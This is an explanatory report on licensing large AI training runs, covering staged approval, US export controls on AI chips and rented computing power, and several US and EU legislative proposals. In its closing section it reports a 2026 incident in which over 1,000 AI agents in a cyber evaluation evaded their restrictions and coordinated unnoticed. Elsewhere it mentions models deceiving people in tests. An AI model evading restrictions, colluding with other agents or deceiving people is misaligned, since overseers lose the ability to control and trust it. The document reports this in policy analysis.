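The deadline would have to be much shorter than the NRC's. An 18-month review would take six times as long as a 90-day run. If a developer had already rented 32,500 H100s at $2.74 an hour, a one-month delay would cost $64 million. Developers would probably apply before reserving the chips, but then the chips might not be available when the license arrived.

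It could also be harder to decide who bears the burden of proof. Mark and Scher think that US courts may treat a license to release a model as a restriction on speech. In that case, the law might need to provide clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify refusing a license. The burden matters most when test results are unclear, because the license would then be refused if the developer had to prove the model safe, but granted if the government had to prove it dangerous.

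A review before training would often give unclear results, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it is trained. An engineer can calculate from a reactor's design how much heat it will produce. An AI developer can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as training compute grows, but can't predict every task the model will learn to do. Mark and Scher want developers to make a case for safe release before development begins. That case could describe how the developer would respond to dangerous abilities, but it could not show that the model lacked them.

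A license granted before training has to depend on things officials can check in advance, mainly the developer's security and its plans for testing and stopping. If the agency waits until training is over, it can test the model itself, but by then it may be too late to prevent some harms. Smith gives the example of a rival country stealing a new model from a poorly secured data center, which the agency could not undo by refusing permission to release the model.

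### Approval in stages

Staged approval divides the decision so that the agency can use new evidence as it appears. The agency would approve the security and the stopping rules before training, review tests of saved checkpoints during the run, and examine the finished model and its safeguards before release. Smith wants evaluations to continue after release because users may find abilities that earlier tests missed.

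Nuclear regulators have long approved projects before settling every safety question. Under rules reproduced by FindLaw, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can issue a construction permit for an incomplete design if the developer has a credible plan to resolve the open questions by the end of construction. When the commission approved TerraPower's permit in March 2026, it stressed that it was not approving the design.

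Three labor unions challenged this approach after the government let a company start building an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, between Detroit and Toledo. The company still had to prove that the plant was safe before operating it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the permit in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William O. Douglas dissented, arguing that the agency had to resolve safety before construction. He warned that once a company had spent millions, the momentum would be on its side. The reactor later received permission to operate, and part of its fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

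The same pressure could build during a training run. Suppose a license for a 10^26 FLOP run requires tests after each quarter of the work. By the third test, the developer would have spent about $144 million at neocloud prices, and stopping could waste nearly all of it. Agreeing on clear stopping rules before the run would make it harder for either side to later change what counts as a dangerous result.

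If the developer pauses training for two days of tests at each of the three checkpoints, the idle chips cost about $12.8 million, or 7 percent of the run's cost. It could instead test a copy of the model on other machines while training continues. But if those tests take five days, the developer will have completed another 5.6 percent of the run before anyone sees the results.

Checkpoint tests can also miss dangerous abilities. A model may acquire one between tests, or show it only after the developer has tuned the model and connected it to other software. In 2024, Smith described the science of AI evaluation as very much in its infancy and noted that even leading developers found new abilities after release. Drug regulators face a similar problem when rare side effects appear only after millions of people have taken a medicine. They can order the company to withdraw the medicine, but nobody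 can recall a published model.

When an agency stops a training run early, a developer or thief who has a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) can continue training it elsewhere. The agency therefore also has to decide who may keep the checkpoints, how securely they must store them, and whether anyone may use them again.

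## Export licenses for AI chips and rented computing power

Companies already need a license from the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips to certain countries and customers. A BIS rule from November 2026 extends this requirement to computing power rented abroad. These licenses control who gets computing power but set no safety standard for the models trained with it.

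The controls apply to three kinds of transaction. An export sends an item from the United States to another country, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes who uses it or what it is used for within a foreign country. A chip can therefore be transferred without leaving its rack, and the November rule depends heavily on this.

### How BIS measures chips

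BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

The H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. Multiplying by the bit length offsets the higher speed of chips on shorter numbers. The H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives almost the same TPP, 15,832. BIS uses the highest value from any format.

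A data-center chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs an export license for the destinations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Slower chips can also need a license if their performance per unit of silicon area is high enough.

For a group of chips, BIS uses aggregate TPP, the sum of the individual values. Regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile already required license applicants to calculate this for each item they wanted to ship. The November rule uses the same sum to measure how much computing power a data center rents out.

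### Controls from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its main controls on AI chips in October 2022, partly because China was using AI to modernize its military. The first version covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and added a license requirement for chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China.

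Two further rules covered the chip supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing items. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled data-center chips unless they could show otherwise.

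The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was much broader. It would have required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes three groups of countries.

| Group | Examples | Access to the most advanced chips |
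|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 partners | Japan, Germany, Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Most other countries | Israel, Singapore | Allowed up to a limit |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Normally refused |

A company in the middle group could have received 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. For larger orders, BIS would normally have granted licenses until the country reached 790 million TPP over 2025 to 2027. That is about 49,900 H100s, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if the country put most of them in one cluster. Data-center operators could have applied for separate authorizations with higher limits. BIS set those limits about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

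The rule would also have required a US company with the broadest authorization to keep at least half of its AI computing power at home and place no more than 7 percent in any one country of the middle group. Another part of the rule controlled the parameters of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. To stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy, BIS made several of the exceptions conditional on the chip owner not selling those companies computing time.

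The rule never took effect in practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to start complying with most of it. Industry and allied governments objected, and that month the new Trump administration announced it would replace the rule rather than enforce it. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, BIS abandoned its clearest restriction on renting chips to Chinese companies.

### The November 2026 rule

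The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the agency collects comments, until January 19, 2027. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

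A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center outside the United States if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Irish subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen would therefore be covered.

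The rule also covers indirect access. If a Singaporean firm rents accelerators to train a model for a Chinese company, BIS treats the capacity as supplied for the Chinese company. Without this provision, the Chinese company could avoid the rule by hiring the Singaporean firm.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between "linked data centers", because BIS adds up their capacity. These are data centers that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, even if their only link is digital. But the total covers only one data center or linked group, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them needing a license. The 7,000 chips would be poorly suited to one large training run, but the company could use them to answer users' questions or run many small experiments.

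It is less clear how to count several covered customers at one site. WilmerHale describes the limit as applying to the total access that covered companies receive there, so ten Chinese startups with 80 H100s each would together exceed it. Katten describes a limit on what the data center provides to "a" covered company and advises operators to track each customer group, which suggests that the startups might be counted separately and each stay below the limit. Whether an operator with many small Chinese customers exceeds the limit may therefore depend on which reading BIS applies.

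#### What a supplier has to know

A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. Under US export rules, knowledge includes being aware that the use is very likely, so a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding obvious questions. BIS expects the supplier to find out how the data center checks its customers, and whether anyone from a listed country owns or controls them.

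If the data center cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a restricted use, and the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. Operators that keep their customer lists secret could therefore lose access to new chips, which puts pressure on operators that BIS may have trouble reaching directly.

#### Operators whose customers change

A company that had no part in the original export may have to apply for a license. Suppose a French operator buys 5,000 H100s for European customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The chips stay in the same building, but BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license. An American company running the French data center would need one too.

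Suppliers that ship without a license have to warn recipients that a later change of use may require one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the control also still applies after the chips are built into foreign products. US export rules normally exempt a foreign-made product if its controlled American content is small enough, but a company that knows of the restricted use can't rely on that exemption for a server containing covered chips.

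The rule does not apply to data centers in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. National Law Review concludes that the text also does not cover computing power rented from them. This rule would therefore not stop a Chinese company that loses its capacity in Malaysia from renting the same number of chips in Virginia.

#### Services that already existed

Operators that were already supplying covered companies with a "significant" volume of computing power before November 19 must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". BIS has not defined "significant" for this purpose, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect the 12 million threshold to apply.

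An operator that applies on time may still be in trouble, because it needs the license itself by the deadline. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule leaves open what happens to an applicant still waiting for an answer. If BIS is slow to decide, the operator may have to either cut off a paying customer or risk its supply of new chips. The comment period closes only 29 days before the deadline, which leaves little time to correct the rule before then.

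#### Recommender systems

Covered companies can rent any amount of computing power for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the customer must use the chips only for this purpose. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify.

BIS excludes recommender systems because, it says, they do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same accelerators could also train a language model, so the exclusion depends on whether someone can check what the customer is running. Katten also found a possible contradiction in BIS's explanation of the rule. Part of the explanation indicates that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license. The firm advises clients to confirm that the exclusion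 is available before relying on it.

### What 12 million TPP can train

BIS did not translate its threshold into chips or training runs, but the formula for training compute can do both. For H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 758 chips
- 758 × 989 trillion × 0.40 = about 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second
- 3.0 × 10^17 × 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days = about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

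A covered company can rent only about 758 H100s at one data center before the operator needs a license. At the October 2026 neocloud rate of $2.74 per H100 per hour, renting that many for 90 days costs about $4.5 million. A training run of 10^26 FLOP requires about 43 times as much computation as those chips can do in 90 days, so it would take them more than ten years. Even the largest Apertus run, which was well below the frontier, would take them about 11 months.

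The threshold is therefore far too low to single out frontier training. WilmerHale calls it notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company in the middle group receive more than twice as much each year without a license. But a low limit is hard to evade by splitting a large order, because a company would need 43 separate data centers to gather 32,500 H100s in portions below the threshold.

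The rule also covers inference, and BIS lists running advanced models among its concerns. If a large model needs a few dozen chips, 758 H100s could run perhaps 20 copies. A Chinese company could exceed the threshold by offering a popular chatbot abroad, without training anything.

Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers, as National Law Review's estimates show.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of one unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
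|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

TPP is easy to calculate from a data sheet, but sets of chips with the same aggregate TPP can differ in training capacity. The B300 has a higher rating than the B200 because Nvidia made it faster on 4-bit numbers, but the two are about equally fast on 16-bit numbers. A developer that trains in 16-bit arithmetic would therefore get about a third less computing from B300s than from B200s at the same aggregate TPP.

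### Countries that need a license for any customer

Under the second part of the rule, suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk that chips in these countries will be passed on to prohibited users unacceptably high. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, and BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system.

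Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this part. A hyperscaler such as Amazon can equip a data center in Singapore without a license, while a Singaporean competitor must apply for one to buy the same chips. The supplier must report each exempt sale to BIS in the following month. According to National Law Review, the report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

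The exemption doesn't cover rented access. If Amazon's data center in Singapore rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, it would exceed the 12 million threshold and need a license like any other operator.

BIS also restricted a third way to get advanced chips, which is to design them and have a foreign foundry make them. Foundries and packaging firms now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls, especially if its designer is based in one of the restricted countries or the five new ones. They also need a license to ship certain data-center chips to any destination if BIS has not approved or authorized the designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that this immediately disrupts business for designers in countries such as Israel, who can't qualify for "authorized" status, unless they already have the separate "approved" status.

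#### The United Arab Emirates

In July 2026 BIS loosened its export controls on the United Arab Emirates. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirati government and approved companies would no longer need licenses for advanced computing items. The companies include the Emirati firms G42 and Core42 and the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI. Commerce Department officials cited the country's help against Iran and its investments in the United States. The easing also covered military equipment, spacecraft and, according to Hawkins (2026) in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, technology for producing oil and gas.

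The November rule kept this arrangement. Other buyers in the Emirates still need a license, but BIS presumes it will approve their applications. The limit on rented computing power applies even to the approved companies. G42 can import as many H100s as it can buy, but it needs a license before it supplies more than about 758 of them to a Chinese customer.

### How BIS decides

A license requirement can work as a ban or as little more than paperwork, depending on how BIS reviews applications. BIS often announces in advance whether it leans toward denying or approving them. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to overcome an expected refusal, while under a presumption of approval, officials need a reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, BIS announces neither presumption.

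| Transaction | How BIS reviews it |
|---|---|
| Most sales of advanced chips to China and the other listed countries, or to companies headquartered there | Presumption of denial |
| Sales of certain lower-performance chips to China and Macau | Case by case |
| Supply of chips to data centers that rent more than 12 million TPP to covered companies | Case by case |
| Sales to the five added countries | Case by case |
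| Sales to the United Arab Emirates and to other countries on older control lists | Presumption of approval |

A Chinese company that wants to buy 1,000 B200s can therefore expect a refusal, while an application to rent it the same chips in a third country is reviewed with no presumption of approval or denial. The difference may make sense, since an operator can cut off a tenant, but chips in China are hard to recover. BIS has not said which factors it will weigh for rented computing power, though for the five added countries it has named national security, the strength of each country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement.

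#### Chip sales to China

Export licensing can change substantially without a new statute, as it did for chip sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. The next month BIS moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speeds below a set limit from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

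The H200 is "lower-performance" only relative to chips such as the B200, which has a TPP of 36,000 and remains under the presumption of denial. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 and more memory, and its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 at which the controls begin.

The first known approvals were for small amounts of H200s. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that the US government had approved the chips for customers in China but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them. BIS has to keep license applications confidential, so the public learns about approvals mainly when companies or officials disclose them. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials treat similar applicants alike.

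The easing is also hard to reconcile with the November rule. BIS may license the sale of H200s to a Chinese company, which could then use them to train any model in China. If the same company rents the chips in Malaysia, the supplier may need one license because the chips are going to Malaysia and another because the tenant is Chinese. The two policies can be consistent if officials approve only sales they consider safe, but the published standards don't specify how officials decide which sales are safe.

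#### A promise to one investor

The July rule for the Emirates included an unusually specific promise by BIS to "favorably review" applications involving chips and servers for MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). MGX had earlier used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the decision and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it.

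The sequence does not prove that the investment influenced BIS, and Commerce gave foreign-policy reasons for the easing as a whole. Still, other applicants can learn little about the standard they have to meet from a rule that promises favorable treatment to one named company.

### Whether BIS can regulate rented computing power

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its powers over commercial exports. The act clearly lets BIS control the shipment of a chip, but lawyers disagree about how far it lets BIS control a customer's use of that chip over a network.

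The government presents the new rule as a "logical extension" of existing controls. Suppliers already needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, and renting chips gives the company much the same computing power. When a data center starts renting to such a company, the use of its chips changes, and BIS treats a change of use abroad as an in-country transfer. On this view, BIS is still regulating American technology, and the rental contract matters only because it determines what the chips are used for.

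The strongest evidence against the view that the 2018 act already lets BIS regulate remote access comes from BIS. It earlier advised that its rules didn't cover renting out computing capacity, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under them. WilmerHale notes that Congress has described the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority and that the bill has not become law. BIS's support isn't an admission that it lacks the power, since an agency may support a bill to remove doubt about a power it already has. But companies could reasonably ask why BIS wanted the bill if the 2018 act was enough.

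The government's argument is strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data center that it knows will serve a Chinese company, because there is a shipment to license. It is somewhat weaker when an operator takes on a Chinese tenant for chips it already has, because BIS then has to rely on the change of use. The 90-day deadline is the hardest part of the rule to defend. If a data center has served the same Chinese customer since 2025, the chips have not moved and their use has not changed. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the license would lift.

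Even so, most operators may comply. BIS threatens to restrict future exports to those that miss the deadline, and its power over new shipments is much less open to dispute. A data center that expects to buy newer accelerators therefore has a strong reason to apply, even if it doubts that the deadline is lawful. Suing would also be harder than in most disputes with federal agencies, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from much of the court review that applies to the others.

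The government may have been divided over whether to issue the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale interprets the wording as a sign of disagreement.

### Rentals before the rule

BIS also claims that some earlier rentals were illegal. The October 2023 controls required a license for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many companies understood this to mean an entity that would receive the chips. BIS now argues that the phrase always included exports on behalf of an entity headquartered in China. This would apply, for instance, if the entity paid for the chips or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data center, with more than 50 percent of the total computing power. BIS says companies in violation should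 report themselves.

This older control and the new one can lead to different results for the same data center. The table assumes that the supplier knew of the Chinese tenant when it shipped the chips.

| H100s in the data center | Rented to one Chinese company | Share | Aggregate TPP rented | License under the 2023 control, as BIS now reads it | License under the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
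| 1,000 | 600 | 60 percent | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20 percent | 31.6 million | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 80 percent | 126.6 million | Yes | Yes |

On BIS's reading, a small operator that stays below 12 million TPP may therefore still have been violating the older control since its chips arrived.

The wording of the 2023 control leaves room for BIS's view, because a company can buy something "for" a customer that never takes possession of it. The 50 percent test is harder to find in the text. National Law Review notes that the 2023 text did not expressly mention computing delivered as a service, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable. In January 2025, the law firm Gibson Dunn described the AI Diffusion Rule as closing a "significant loophole" that had let companies from China and other listed countries rent computing power abroad. This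 suggests that the industry saw a gap in the earlier rules, which would have been smaller if the largest of those rentals had already required a license.

Operators with large Chinese customers now have to decide whether to report deals they thought were lawful. Self-disclosure usually earns a company more lenient treatment, but it would also give BIS a record of the deal and might mean accepting an interpretation of the 2023 control that a court could reject. Katten recommends that companies speak with a lawyer before disclosing anything.

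## Proposals to license training runs

In the United States, a developer can start a training run of any size without government approval. Export licenses control who may receive advanced chips abroad, but they don't cover training at home on chips a company already has. A domestic training license would require a developer to satisfy officials about its security, testing and plans for stopping the run before it started any run above a set scale.

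In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate panel that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. The same month, Microsoft proposed licenses for highly capable models and for the data centers that train them. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues more cautiously reserved licenses for the riskiest activities, where lighter rules seemed inadequate.

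### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, has published one of the more specific plans, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The plan proposes separate licenses for training a model, running a large data center and building applications.

A developer would need a license for any training run above 10^25 FLOP. To get one, it would submit a plan for managing the risks of developing and deploying the model, including procedures for shutting it down if it proved too dangerous. On H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed, a run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 3,250 chips for 90 days, and would cost about $19 million at October 2026 neocloud prices. The largest training run for Apertus, a Swiss public project, used about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP if its chips also ran at 40 percent of peak speed, so a slightly bigger version would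 have needed a license.

The compute license would apply to cloud providers and data centers with a capacity above 10^17 FLOP per second. They would have to track their hardware and run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and what the purchase is for. ControlAI intends these duties to keep large amounts of computing power out of unregulated AI development. A provider would presumably have to ask a customer planning a large run for its training license, which would give the regulator a way to find developers that never applied.

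The limit for data centers is very low. About 101 H100s reach 10^17 FLOP per second at peak speed on 16-bit numbers, and half as many reach it on 8-bit numbers. ControlAI does not specify which format counts. A facility with 101 H100s would need almost eight years to perform 10^25 operations, the other threshold, so it could not practically train a model above that threshold. A low limit makes it harder for a developer to spread its work over many small sites, but it would also place tracking and KYC duties on a company that owns 13 servers.

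A company that builds an application on a licensed model would need the third license. It would have to declare the purpose and the sector, such as medicine, and apply again if it made the model more capable. Approval would be automatic if the application closely resembled one that already had a license. ControlAI argues that without this license, a developer could build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval only for one narrow use.

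The plan would ban developers from building, at any scale, systems that can surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environments, or improve other AI systems. Developers already use their models to write code for the next ones, so the last of these bans could make much ordinary work illegal unless the regulator read it narrowly. A second version of the plan, which ControlAI published for use in any country, would let the regulator revoke an offender's licenses, delete its AI systems and prosecute it.

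In the American version of its proposal, ControlAI would build the regulator from the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and make it an independent agency. The President would nominate its commissioners and the Senate would confirm them for staggered terms, with the seats split almost evenly between the parties. Fees from companies could pay for the agency. A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

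### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on September 23, 2026 would go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

The definition of superintelligence changed while the sponsors were preparing the bill. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it to include systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," which could have covered a model that was only as good as people at many tasks. The definition in the later announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains.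 Both definitions also include any system able to disempower humanity or overthrow the government.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as a model's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Developers have seen existing models deceive people in tests, so the ban's reach would depend largely on how well a model had to perform before it was covered.

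For other advanced models, the criteria for requiring a permit could change. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reports that the head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have exclusive authority to set and update them. The department could raise the threshold as hardware improved, or lower it if smaller models became dangerous. Developers planning a run a year ahead would have less certainty than if the law fixed the threshold.

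Accounts of the bill differ on what developers must do before training. Roll Call reports that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need authorization to develop qualifying models as well as to distribute them, and The News International describes permits for training. A developer that only had to file a plan could start training while officials reviewed it, but one that needed authorization would have to wait for approval.

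The department would monitor advanced systems at every stage and inspect powerful models before release. According to Tom's Guide, it could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it. People who recklessly violated the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could lose their permission to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets. Individual employees could be barred from the industry for ten years, according to The News International. These penalties would be much harder to treat as a business cost than a fine of a few million dollars.

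The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer endorsing the bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also warns about superintelligence, praised the sponsors for acting but wanted a more measured approach.

#### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. Rob Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an essay based on a podcast episode, reports that they won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda. But the bill was still in committee after the election, and The News International reported that it was unclear whether moderate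 Democrats would support it. If the bill does not pass before the old Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Even a united party would need Republican votes.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republican votes needed if every Democrat votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
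| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 40 |

Wiblin thinks 60 senators would probably support some AI bill, since Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have pushed for action. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and Wiblin expects supporters to struggle to override a veto without weakening the bill. He sees more hope for narrower measures, such as protecting whistleblowers or requiring companies to secure their models' parameters against theft before training more powerful models. The security requirement would place a condition on training without creating a general license.

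### Rules that stop short of a license

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let developers train without permission, but the largest would have to undergo continuous outside checks, and the Secretary of Commerce could halt a run in an emergency. Its sponsors include the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by stopping the original run early and continuing under another name. A company's duties increase with its size, which is measured together with that of its affiliates over the previous three years.

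| Developer | Size | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any developer that has started training such a model | Publish a report on each model at release, and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously |

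The government would license the verifiers, called independent verification organizations. To get a license, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that its testing methods were adequate. The government would revoke the license if models the verifier had verified failed to meet the required level of safety, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

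According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through weapons assistance, certain autonomous crimes or loss of control.

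A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Leaving 32,500 H100s idle for 45 days would cost about $96 million at neocloud prices. A developer that ignored the order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, almost five times the daily rent for those chips. A willful violation would be a crime.

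The Commerce Department could raise the act's thresholds but not lower them. This would protect small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its authority, but the department would have to ask Congress to lower them if better algorithms made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP dangerous. The act would also stop states from adding their own requirements for catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting.

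Anthropic's draft bill would give officials less power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. A spokesperson says in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* that the bill reflects proposals the company had promoted since June.

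On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger rules that would require developers to assess risks before training and let the government block models that failed independent tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also suggested a 60-to-90-day wait before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

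An older Senate bill, S. 2938, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they took part in a federal evaluation program at the Department of Energy. Congress Docket, a site that summarizes bills, lists fines of at least $1 million a day. Because the bill would control deployment, a developer could finish training a system before the program could restrict it.

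#### Notification in the European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main run begins, because they plan large runs well ahead. A developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, but it has to follow the rules while the Commission considers this.

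The developer can start training without waiting for an answer. It must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give the developer good reason to prepare, but they chiefly concern access to the market and would not let the Commission delay a training run in the United States.

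| Proposal or law | Trigger | Duty before training | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP | Get a license | Refuse or revoke the license, or shut the model down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Set by a new department | File a plan or, in some accounts, get authorization | Disconnect, modify or disable the system |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations | No approval | Suspend development if the risk is imminent |
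| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission once the developer knows the run will cross the threshold | Restrict the model or withdraw it from the market |

### The case for acting before training

Supporters of licensing want the government to act before anyone can steal or misuse a model. Some harms can also happen before release. In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got around their restrictions and coordinated with one another, and the company did not notice for days. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, argues that the incident shows developers cannot police themselves. Sanders and Casar also point out that several companies had promised to stop development if it outpaced their safeguards, and they want a law that holds the companies to that promise.

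The incident is a stronger argument for a license with strict security conditions than for judging a model's abilities in advance. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation. Inspectors could have checked beforehand whether the test environment was properly isolated, but they could not have predicted everything the agents would try.

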